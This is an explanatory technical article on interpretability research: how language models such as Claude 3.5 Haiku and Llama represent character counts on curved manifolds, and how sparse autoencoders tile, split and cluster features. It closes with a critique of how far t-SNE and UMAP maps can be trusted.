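A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, and rippling is a side effect of it. Suppose each count should be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all the others. This is possible in 150 dimensions but not in five or six. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the result with points around a circle. In a simplified five-dimensional version, the point at angle *θ* is

(1, √2 cos *θ*, √2 sin *θ*, √2 cos 2*θ*, √2 sin 2*θ*) / √5

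and the similarity of two points separated by an angle *φ* is (1 + 2 cos *φ* + 2 cos 2*φ*)/5. This is 1 for identical points and falls to 0 at 72°. It is −0.2 at 90°, returns to 0 at 144°, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. In space, the curve bends back and forth instead of making one plain loop. Haiku's count vectors show the same pattern, with negative similarity at moderate distances and positive similarity further away. It is the same kind of interference as in superposition, here among values of one variable.

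A simulation also produced ripples. The researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each one attract its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repel the rest. They call rippled curves optimal, which here means optimal for the chosen pattern of similarity. The simulation doesn't show that training optimizes for the same pattern, and the statistics of text could also produce ripples.

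The five-dimensional curve also has a useful symmetry, in that a single linear operation can move every point forward by the same angle. The operation rotates the first pair of waves by that angle and the second pair by twice as much. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most rippled curves, including those from their simulation, don't have this symmetry.

### Comparing the count with the line width

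The symmetry matters in the next step, when Haiku compares the current character count with the width of earlier lines. Each newline token encodes the length of the line before it on a similar curve. Before the comparison, the cosine similarity between the count and width vectors peaks at about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. The weights of one attention head, which the researchers call a boundary head, rotate one curve relative to the other. The similarity then reaches almost 1, and the best match for each count is a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the two sets of vectors had almost no relation.

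A boundary head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left, so one head is not enough. Haiku has several, each with a different offset, and their combined output separates all the relevant distances.

This is better evidence that shape matters than any we have for the weekday circle. A single set of weights shifts the whole range of counts by a small amount, which would not work if the counts sat at arbitrary points in a few dimensions. The evidence also comes from the model's own weights, although the researchers trained the readouts that produced the vectors for counts and widths. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test on the same model.

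Gurnee and colleagues used their account to cause errors. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing line lengths, these heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, mostly strings used in code or as separators, lowered it a lot. The drop correlated with how much each string drew the counting heads' attention away from their usual targets.

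### Deciding whether the next word fits

The last step, deciding whether to break the line, is simpler. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next token vary in nearly perpendicular directions, with only a slight curve. If one plots the first number horizontally and the second vertically, the model should break the line at every point above the diagonal. The "aluminum" example, with 8 characters left and 10 needed (counting the space and a full stop), is above the diagonal, while "tin", which needs 5, is below it. Because this boundary is straight, a later layer can read the answer linearly. If both numbers increased along the same direction, the model could read only something like their sum, and 8 left with 10 needed would look the same as 10 left with 8 needed.

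On real text, the flat boundary found from average activations scored a place where the line should break higher than one where it shouldn't in 91% of random pairs. Some errors come from wrong guesses about the next word. The account doesn't explain how the model handles words that span several tokens.

### Training a model towards the helix

If the helix helps a model count, making it more regular should improve the line breaks. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, which also represents the character count on a helix-like curve. They trained two small add-ons to the model's weights. The first learned from correctly wrapped text in the usual way. The second received no feedback on the model's output. Its training mainly moved the average activation for each count *c* towards a point on an ideal helix,

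(cos(2π*c*/155), sin(2π*c*/155), *c*/155),

measured along three chosen directions in layer 5. A smaller part of the loss controlled how widely activations for the same count could spread.

The original model placed its first line break an average of 13.5 characters from the right place. Training on the helix lowered this error to 7.3 characters, and ordinary training lowered it to 4.6. The difference between the two methods was only 0.4 characters when the model had five or more earlier lines to learn the width from.

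So a description of the model's geometry was enough to improve its behaviour, but the best model was not the one with the best helix. The ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the original model's activations along the three directions, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after training on the helix. Todd and colleagues also trained the model towards other targets:

| Training target | Average error (characters) |
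|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, along one direction | 7.9 |
| Circle without the straight axis | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |

Training a single direction to give the count produces an improvement of 5.6 characters, compared with 6.2 for the helix. Most of the benefit therefore comes from specifying what to count, and the helical shape adds a little. This doesn't show that a straight line would be enough inside the model, because the training fixes only one direction and the model can still use a curve in the others.

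Two further tests suggest that the three chosen directions contain only a small part of what the model uses. Copying the trained models' positions on the helix into the original model lowered its error only from 13.5 to 12.9. Removing the three directions from the original model had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, but removing the top three principal components of the count averages raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Training towards the helix must have improved the model partly by changing other parts of its activations.

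Shape made more difference in a parallel experiment on questions about months, where the targets were base-10 circles. The best model trained on circles reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 36.3% for the original model, 60.5% for training on evenly spaced points on a line and 71.9% for ordinary training. When the researchers assigned the numbers to the wrong positions on the circles, accuracy fell to 10.2%. Copying only the circles into the original model again had almost no effect.

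Neither experiment tested whether Llama rotates its count curve as Haiku does. The experiments show that an idealised shape can be a useful training target, but not that the original model calculates with that shape.

### Two descriptions of the same mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues describe line breaking in terms of both features and geometry. In the feature description, a feature for "35–55 characters so far" and one for the width of the previous line together activate a feature for being near the limit. That feature and one for "aluminum" as the next word together activate a feature that predicts a newline. In the geometric description, the model builds a curve, rotates it against another, and separates two quantities with a flat boundary. The researchers regard the two descriptions as equivalent for the character count, except for what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

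The feature description doesn't show that the ten count features are positions on one curve, and it splits a single rotation into many separate interactions between features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax". The geometric description requires knowing the variable in advance, because one has to average activations for each of its values. That is easy for a character count but hard for most of what a text is about. The researchers had only the feature description for the choice of "aluminum" as the next word.

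The researchers also needed the features to find the geometry. They first trained readouts and patched activations, but they were looking for the wrong quantities and didn't expect the model to store the line width only at newlines. The features helped them identify the right variables, though at first they saw only dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to newlines. The roles of these features became clear when the researchers measured them on text wrapped to known widths.

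## How sparse autoencoders break up a manifold

The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku each cover one stretch of the same curve. Researchers call this tiling. It happens because each feature has a single decoder vector, so on its own it can represent only points along a straight line. An SAE therefore needs several features to represent a curve, and the sparsity penalty favours solutions in which few of them are active at once.

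### Covering a circle

Suppose *n* decoder vectors of length 1 point to evenly spaced places on a circle of radius 1. If only one feature can be active, the best one for any point on the circle is the nearest. If the point is at an angle *θ* from that feature's vector, the best strength is cos *θ* and the remaining error is sin *θ*. The worst case is halfway between two vectors, at an angle of π/*n* (180°/*n*), so

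worst error = sin(π/*n*)

If two neighbouring features can be active together, the error is zero for any *n* above two, because a positive combination of their vectors reaches every point between them. More features then can't improve the reconstruction, but they can still lower the loss if the SAE penalises the total strength of its code. Halfway between two vectors, this total is 1/cos(π/*n*), which approaches 1 as *n* grows:

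| Features on the circle | Worst error, one active | Total strength halfway between two vectors, both active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 1.01 |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on such a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided it into successively shorter stretches, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features.

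### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE could also rebuild a curve without tiling it. Two features at right angles to each other could give the horizontal and vertical position of every point on a circle, if their codes could be negative. Bhalla and colleagues call this "capture". Like Engels and colleagues, they treat an activation as a sum of parts that can each have several dimensions, in this case points on a few manifolds. An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of features rebuilds every point on it to within a small error, and the group has no more features than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions. For a circle, that limit is two. An SAE with non-negative codes can't meet this limit for a circle centred on zero, which needs at least three features because two reach only the wedge between their vectors.

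Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE captures a manifold in *k* dimensions if its dictionary contains *k* features that span exactly those dimensions, the SAE reconstructs the manifold well, and no two features have a cosine similarity of 1/(2*k* − 1) or more in absolute value. The last condition stops other features from substituting for those *k* features. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for the six-dimensional curve of character counts. Seven features spaced evenly around a circle exceed it, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.62.

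The theorem assumes the right group is already in the dictionary, and it applies to an idealised procedure for choosing the active features, not to the trained encoder. It therefore shows when an SAE with the right directions would use them, but gives no reason to expect training to find those directions.

An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold can break it up in two ways. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and features for different stretches are rarely active together. In dilution, several overlapping features are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Both can give a good reconstruction, so which one has occurred can't be inferred from a low error.

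To see when each one occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, six each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest entries of each code, with 512 dictionary features and *k* between 3 and 25.

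Capture worked best at about *k* = 4. At low *k*, unrelated manifolds shared features, and at high *k*, many redundant features were active at each point. This best value is surprisingly low, because four of these manifolds occupy 10.5 dimensions on average, and four active features can't rebuild most such inputs exactly. Even with known manifolds, the best *k* also depended on the measure. The features separated most cleanly into one group per manifold at a *k* of about 8 to 16.

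The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 33,000 and 66,000 features. They tested the SAEs on curves for quantities such as age, temperature, colour and year. On average, reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. They conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds.

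Some features cover scattered points on a curve rather than one continuous stretch. In most of the SAEs, some features for years were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. This splits the curve into two simpler quantities, much like the base-10 circles that Llama uses for addition. For days of the week, features responded to individual days, but the shape of the region where each feature was active depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength divided it with straight boundaries.

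### Grouping the fragments

If a manifold is spread over many features, someone who wants to study it has to find out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature *i* has a value *sᵢ* of 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and the probability of a whole pattern is proportional to

exp(Σ *hᵢsᵢ* + Σ *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ*)

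where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number *hᵢ* accounts for how common a feature is by itself. The coupling *Jᵢⱼ* is positive if two features tend to be active together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. For example, if two features are active together only because each often accompanies a third, their own coupling is zero.

Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mix of both. The method therefore searches for groups with strong couplings, regardless of sign, and then uses PCA to check whether each group's codes vary in only a few dimensions.

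In one dictionary for Llama, this procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which concerned the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They used labelled data to select three features each for colours, days and temperatures, and compared the couplings with four other measures on these features. The couplings separated the three sets clearly, while the similarity of decoder vectors did not.

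That comparison involved only nine features, and the Ising model worked about as well as a much simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is. Decoder similarity does not always fail, since Engels and colleagues used it to find the circles for days and months. It suits features that tile a flat circle, but features that capture a manifold may be at right angles to one another, which makes their decoder similarity zero.

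The Ising method also has weaknesses. Two separate concepts that often occur together can have a strong coupling without sharing a manifold. Negative couplings are hard to measure for rare features, because two independent features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens are active together on only about one token in a million. Dilution is the hardest case, because many features respond to parts of several manifolds, which blurs the groups. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround and want new tools that look for manifolds directly.

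Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows what one can miss by reading features one at a time. In its example, words lie along a curve ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE reconstructs the curve from 23 features, but none of their automatically generated labels mentions rhyme. The labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", the word "correlation", and "Geometry descriptions involving triangle sides and right triangles".

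The common pattern is partly visible, because 17 of the 23 labels refer to a word or part of a word that contains "or". Someone who saw the labels together would probably notice the spelling, though perhaps not that the curve concerns how words end. Picking these 23 out of tens of thousands of features is harder. Goodfire found the curve with an automatic method that it had not yet published. The company develops such methods for applications such as safer AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that existing tools fall short.

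### Larger dictionaries

One might hope that a larger dictionary would solve the problem, but extra features can go to the same manifolds. Michaud and colleagues model training as a choice of how many features to give to each concept. If concept *i* is present with probability *pᵢ* and has a loss of *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) when it gets *nᵢ* features, training minimises

Σ *pᵢLᵢ*(*nᵢ*), with a fixed total number of features.

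A concept with a single direction needs only one feature, but a sparse autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by adding features to a manifold. Suppose a manifold is present on 1% of tokens and another feature would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The average loss over all tokens would fall by 0.00001, about as much as from learning a new concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. The autoencoder would therefore add the manifold feature before learning concepts rarer than that.

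They assume that the *i*th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1 + *α*)), and that the loss on a manifold falls in proportion to *n*^(−*β*), where *n* is the number of features assigned to it. If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size. If *β* is smaller, it grows only in proportion to the dictionary size raised to the power (1 + *β*)/(1 + *α*). With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million concepts.

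Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows the two exponents for real models. They estimate *α* at about 0.5 to 0.7 from two SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Feature frequency in those two SAEs fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But their formula makes the slope −(1 + *α*), so these slopes would give a negative *α*, which is on the harmless side of the threshold. They also caution that dictionary features may not occur as often as the concepts behind them.

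The loss exponent *β* depends on the manifold's shape. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, *β* was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, or four for a circle.

The encoder probably explains this. To be active only within 20° of its vector on a circle of radius 1, a feature has to subtract a threshold of cos 20°, or 0.94, from its reading. With the same threshold, the feature is never active at radius 0.5, where its reading never exceeds 0.5. At radius 2 it is active within 62°, so no single threshold limits the feature to a narrow stretch of the circle at every radius.

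The circles for days and months in GPT-2 vary in radius, which Michaud and colleagues regard as probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. But they tested only SAEs with thresholds. A TopK SAE ranks its readings, and doubling the radius of a circle doesn't change the ranking, so a TopK SAE may still be able to tile a manifold finely.

They also looked for signs of fine tiling in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, where it would produce nearly parallel decoder vectors. Few features had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features with a neighbour at a similarity above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they inspected, those neighbours were never active in 250 million tokens. Neighbours on a flat circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only when at least 26 features tile it, so this check could easily miss a coarser tiling.

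Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied how much larger dictionaries help in practice, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For a fixed number of active features, they describe the reconstruction error by

error = *An*^(−*a*) + *B*

where *n* is the dictionary size, *a* is the rate of improvement and *B* is a floor that no dictionary size can remove. At one layer of GPT-4, earlier researchers had found a rate of 0.181, which means that a dictionary ten times as large removes about a third of the error above the floor.

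Zaher and colleagues first fitted the rate with *B* set to zero, because most Gemma layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to separate *B* from *a*. The fitted rate was lower in layers where the activations curve more, and in the larger model curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers. Together, curvature and the number of dimensions along which activations vary locally predicted the rate in blocks of layers left out of the fit (*R*² of 0.83 and 0.96 in the two models). Curvature also changes with depth, but no formula based on depth alone predicted the rate as well.

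Because these properties rise and fall together in Gemma, the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds in which they varied them independently. The table gives the share of the variation (*R*²) that each property accounts for, among manifolds with at least seven local dimensions:

| | Local dimensions alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement with dictionary size | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
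| Error at the largest dictionary size | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Tiling may explain why the number of dimensions affects the rate. Halving the length of each tile takes twice as many features on a curve, but 16 times as many on a four-dimensional surface. Curvature matters because each small group of active features spans only a flat region, and a more curved manifold bends away from that region sooner. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

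The "wall" in the title is less certain. With one active feature on a circle, the error falls towards zero as the dictionary grows, so curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent floor on the error. Zaher and colleagues could fit *B* at only six Gemma layers, and they leave open what would happen with unlimited features. Their measurements also describe the whole cloud of activations in a layer, so they don't show that the manifolds of individual concepts cause the error.

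### Different features from the same data

If a circle is continuous, rotating all seven of its decoder vectors by the same angle doesn't change the worst error. The loss is also the same for every rotation, so two training runs can produce different but equally good tilings. Fewer rotations work equally well if the model uses only seven separate points, as it seems to for weekdays, because one feature per day then fits exactly and a rotated set generally does not.

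In a plane, the two tilings would still look alike, because each of the seven vectors in one set is within 25.7° of a vector in the other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Tilings can differ more in higher dimensions. For example, a direction in six dimensions can have a cosine similarity of only 0.41 to the nearest of six perpendicular axes.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much dictionaries differ when only the random starting values change. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 were. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any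 one had no counterpart in the other eight.

The overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more active features and rose with longer training. Many of the unmatched features had convincing labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They matched features across runs by their decoder vectors alone, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features mattered much less for reconstruction and for predicting the next token. Their labels often described fragments of words or punctuation, as do most of the labels on Goodfire's rhyme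 curve. Goodfire does not report whether the features on that curve recur across runs.

The unstable features differed between runs but covered mostly the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run yields different axes for the same region. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

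This fits the idea of equally good tilings, but it is weak evidence that manifolds cause the instability in GPT-2. The unstable features there spread over about 60% of the activation's dimensions, far more than a circle or a character-count curve occupies. Instability also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs trained with a penalty on total strength had under 1% unstable features, though they reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately. Training the TopK SAEs for longer lowered their share only to about 8%.

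Bhalla and colleagues tested the link with manifolds more directly by comparing different types of SAE on Llama. The SAEs' decoder vectors matched poorly, and so did their codes on ordinary text. But on inputs from a particular manifold, their codes arranged the points in very similar ways. Some agreement is expected, because an SAE that reconstructs a curve accurately must keep its points distinguishable, whatever features it uses.

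## Clusters and large-scale structure in feature dictionaries

Dictionary features with related meanings have similar decoder vectors, and the features that tile a curve are one example. Bricken and colleagues noticed this pattern in 2023 when they trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model. They found groups of features for the same kind of text, and the groups were larger in larger dictionaries.

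Bricken and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for it, which was active throughout such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 entries had many more. They call this feature splitting. The division into letters and digits matches a difference in what comes next. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a digit token, and the digit feature raises the scores of digits as the next token much less than the letter feature does.

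In 2024 Anthropic's researchers saw the same thing in Claude 3 Sonnet. One San Francisco feature in a dictionary of 1 million entries became two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. The decoder vectors closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included those for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were farther still.

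### Why features split

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model itself contains tight clusters of very specific features, and that a small dictionary represents each cluster with one general feature. A rival explanation is that the SAE creates the specific features by combining directions that the model represents separately.

Suppose a model represents "French" and "legal text" as directions at right angles, and a French contract activates both at strength 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two active features, with a total strength of 2, to reconstruct the activation. A third feature halfway between the two directions can reconstruct it alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If French legal text is common enough, adding this combined feature can lower the SAE's loss, whether the SAE penalises total strength or the number of active features.

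If the dictionary also has a combined feature for French medical text, that feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "French" and 0.5 with "French legal text". The dictionary then has a cluster of French features, even though the model's own directions for French, law and medicine are all at right angles, so a cluster in a dictionary doesn't necessarily reflect one in the model.

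In theory, a weak enough penalty avoids this. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows, for an idealised case, that the angles in the dictionary approach those in the data as the sparsity penalty goes to zero. But real SAEs need a substantial penalty to be sparse at all. They can also reconstruct data well with the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

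Bricken and colleagues also found that features could merge as well as split between one dictionary size and the next, so splitting doesn't produce a neat tree. Several newer SAEs impose more order. In a Matryoshka SAE, the dictionary is divided into nested parts, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so training favors keeping general features general. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on Gemma 2 2B with nested dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 features. It reconstructed activations better than ordinary dictionaries cut down to the same sizes, but the features of the cut-down dictionaries were more interpretable.

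Nesting alone does not assign each specific feature to a general one. A common rule treats one feature as the parent of another if the second is active only when the first is. Cao (2026), in *Tree SAE*, shows that this rule often pairs features with unrelated meanings. For example, a feature that is active on nearly every token would count as the parent of almost any other feature. Cao's SAE adds a condition on how parent and child contribute to the reconstruction, and it learns more hierarchical pairs than earlier SAEs. But because the training builds in a hierarchy, finding one afterwards is only weak evidence that the underlying model has it.

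### Closeness and joint activity

"Related" can mean that two features have similar decoder vectors or that they tend to be active together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure joint activity by

ρ = E[*fⱼfₖ*] / √(E[*fⱼ*²] E[*fₖ*²])

where *fⱼ* and *fₖ* are the strengths of the two features and E is the average over inputs. It is 0 if the features are never active together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional. They prove that ρ and the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors don't constrain each other, even in an SAE that reconstructs perfectly. Either one can be 0 while the other is 1.

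Feature splitting can produce features that are close but not active together. Suppose a general feature splits into three that share its decoder vector, each covering a third of its activity, with no overlap. The cosine similarity between any two of the four decoder vectors is 1. The general feature has a ρ of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each part, but the parts have a ρ of 0 with one another. The opposite occurred in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where features that were always active together tended to be at right angles.

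Whether two features count as active together also depends on the length of text considered. The letter and digit features for base64 are rarely active on the same token, but they are often active in the same passage.

Neither measure shows whether two features do the same thing in the model. Suvorikova and colleagues also compare how the output changes when each feature is removed. If the rest of the network is linear, the similarity of these changes is ρ times the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors after the network has transformed them. Two features with parallel decoder vectors therefore score zero if they are never active together. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) similarly points out that two features can jointly activate a feature in a later layer even if neither has a decoder vector close to the later feature's.

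The type of SAE affects how close its decoder vectors can get. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that inner products between decoder vectors in standard dictionaries for vision models were sharply concentrated around zero. An SAE based on matching pursuit, which chooses active features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had many more pairs with nonzero inner products. Such a dictionary can contain nearly parallel features as long as they aren't active on the same input.

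### Parallelograms and word length

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic search for structure in a whole dictionary. It studies Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs at three scales, which the paper names after atoms, brains and galaxies.

At the smallest scale, they looked for "crystals", groups of four vectors like those for man, woman, king and queen. Four vectors *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* form a parallelogram if *b* − *a* equals *d* − *c*, and a trapezoid if the two differences have the same direction but different lengths. In either case, one direction in activation space would represent one relation, such as the step from a country to its capital. The researchers computed the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouped similar differences with a standard clustering method.

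On the dictionary, this search "found mostly noise". To find out why, the researchers examined the model's own activations for pairs of words with known relations. They used an early layer, where many dictionary features correspond to single tokens. Most of the expected parallelograms were badly distorted there too, and word length was the largest source of variation among the differences between the paired words' activations.

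Suppose, with invented numbers, that going from a country to its capital adds 3 along one direction, and that a second direction records the number of letters in the name. Going from Austria to Vienna removes one letter, and going from Switzerland to Bern removes seven. The differences are (3, −1) and (3, −7), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.66. Without the second direction, they match exactly.

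Li and colleagues removed such "distractor" directions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which keeps the directions where differences vary a lot between relations and little within each relation. The clusters became much tighter. However, some improvement is guaranteed because LDA uses labels for which word pairs share a relation. If there are fewer pairs than dimensions, it can separate even randomly labelled groups. A test on held-out pairs or with shuffled labels would show how much of the improvement is real, but Li and colleagues describe neither. They did find that relations were easier to separate in layer 12 than in early layers, which is some indirect evidence of real structure, since chance separation should be about equally easy in every layer.

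The paper's abstract lists crystals among the dictionary's structures, but the improved parallelograms are in the activations for words, so there is little evidence that the dictionary features themselves form crystals.

### Lobes

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues tested whether features that are active in the same documents also have similar decoder vectors. They used a layer 12 SAE with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 were active per token. They ran Gemma on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two features as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block.

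They compared five measures of co-occurrence. The one that best matched the geometry was the phi coefficient,

φ = (*m*₁₁*m*₀₀ − *m*₁₀*m*₀₁) / √(*n*₁(*n* − *n*₁)*n*₂(*n* − *n*₂))

Here *m*₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, *m*₀₀ the number with neither, and *m*₁₀ and *m*₀₁ the numbers with only one of them. The two features occur in *n*₁ and *n*₂ of the *n* blocks. Suppose each feature occurs in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are independent, they share about 10 blocks and φ is about 0. If they share 50, φ is 0.44. Bhalla and colleagues describe how features that are active almost everywhere dominate raw counts of joint activity. This problem affects φ less because the formula adjusts for how common each feature is.

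Li and colleagues then divided the features into a few groups using only these coefficients, not the decoder vectors. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. Allowing a third group mainly split the English features between short messages and dialogue on one side and scientific papers on the other. They call these groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain.

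To test whether features in the same lobe are also close together in activation space, they clustered the features a second time, by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above the agreement after shuffling the second grouping's labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector. On held-out features, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random vectors.

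These results rule out chance, but a large number of standard deviations doesn't mean the relation is strong. For two unrelated lists of 16,000 numbers, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so even a weak correlation of 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. The relation is also coarse, holding for a few large groups. Pairs of features with similar decoder vectors tend to have higher phi coefficients, though less so in layer 0 than in layer 12.

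Both comparisons are also weak tests. Random vectors have no connection to text, so an arrangement that beats them could come from the model, the SAE or the documents. Tokens typical of code occur together regardless of the model. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the result, they still got many features for single tokens, and some that were active on scattered parts of code or mathematical typesetting. Some of the joint activity that defines a code lobe could therefore appear in an untrained model. The comparisons with shuffled labels and random vectors don't show whether the decoder vectors would also be close together in such a model.

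### What the maps can invent

Li and colleagues illustrated the lobes with t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP. Most of the evidence on how far to trust such maps comes from biology, where researchers use them to sort cells by the activity of thousands of genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after mapping. The average dissimilarity was above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no overlap and 0.7 means about 14 of the 30 neighbours are shared. The paper also identified groups of cells in which all the cells were equally far apart. That distance was small in some groups and large in others, but the maps spread both kinds out in the same way.

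The last result matters for dictionaries because features that are nearly at right angles to one another are nearly equidistant. Any two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart. A plane has room for only three equidistant points, so a flat map of thousands of such features has to show some as closer together than others, even if their actual distances don't differ.

Chari and Pachter also fitted a UMAP map to one set of cells, then used it to place points that were spread evenly in the original space. On the map, these points appeared to share the structure of the cell data. Placing one dictionary on a map fitted to another could create false agreement in the same way. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by fitting one map to several dictionaries together.

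Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), replying in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, accept that the maps distort distances but argue that Chari and Pachter judged them by inadequate measures. They found that the maps contain useful information when judged by whether neighbours and known classes stay together. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists known artefacts, including nonexistent paths and exaggerated gaps between clusters.

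This dispute affects impressions taken from a map alone, such as how many separate clusters a dictionary has or whether a chain of features connects two topics. It hardly affects the lobes or the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because both come from calculations that don't depend on a map.

### The shape of the whole dictionary

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues asked whether the cloud of points formed by the decoder vectors is equally wide in all directions. They computed the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, each of which is the variance along one principal component. Their null model was a round Gaussian cloud, whose measured eigenvalues are not exactly equal because a finite sample is always uneven. For 16,384 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue should be about 1.9 times the average and the hundredth about 1.7 times, by random matrix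 theory.

The dictionary's eigenvalues fell much faster, roughly as a power of their rank. Li and colleagues fitted the exponent to the 100 largest. The last column follows from the fitted exponents and, for random vectors, from the theory:

| Vectors | Exponent | Largest eigenvalue divided by the hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, layer 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 |
| SAE, layer 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 |
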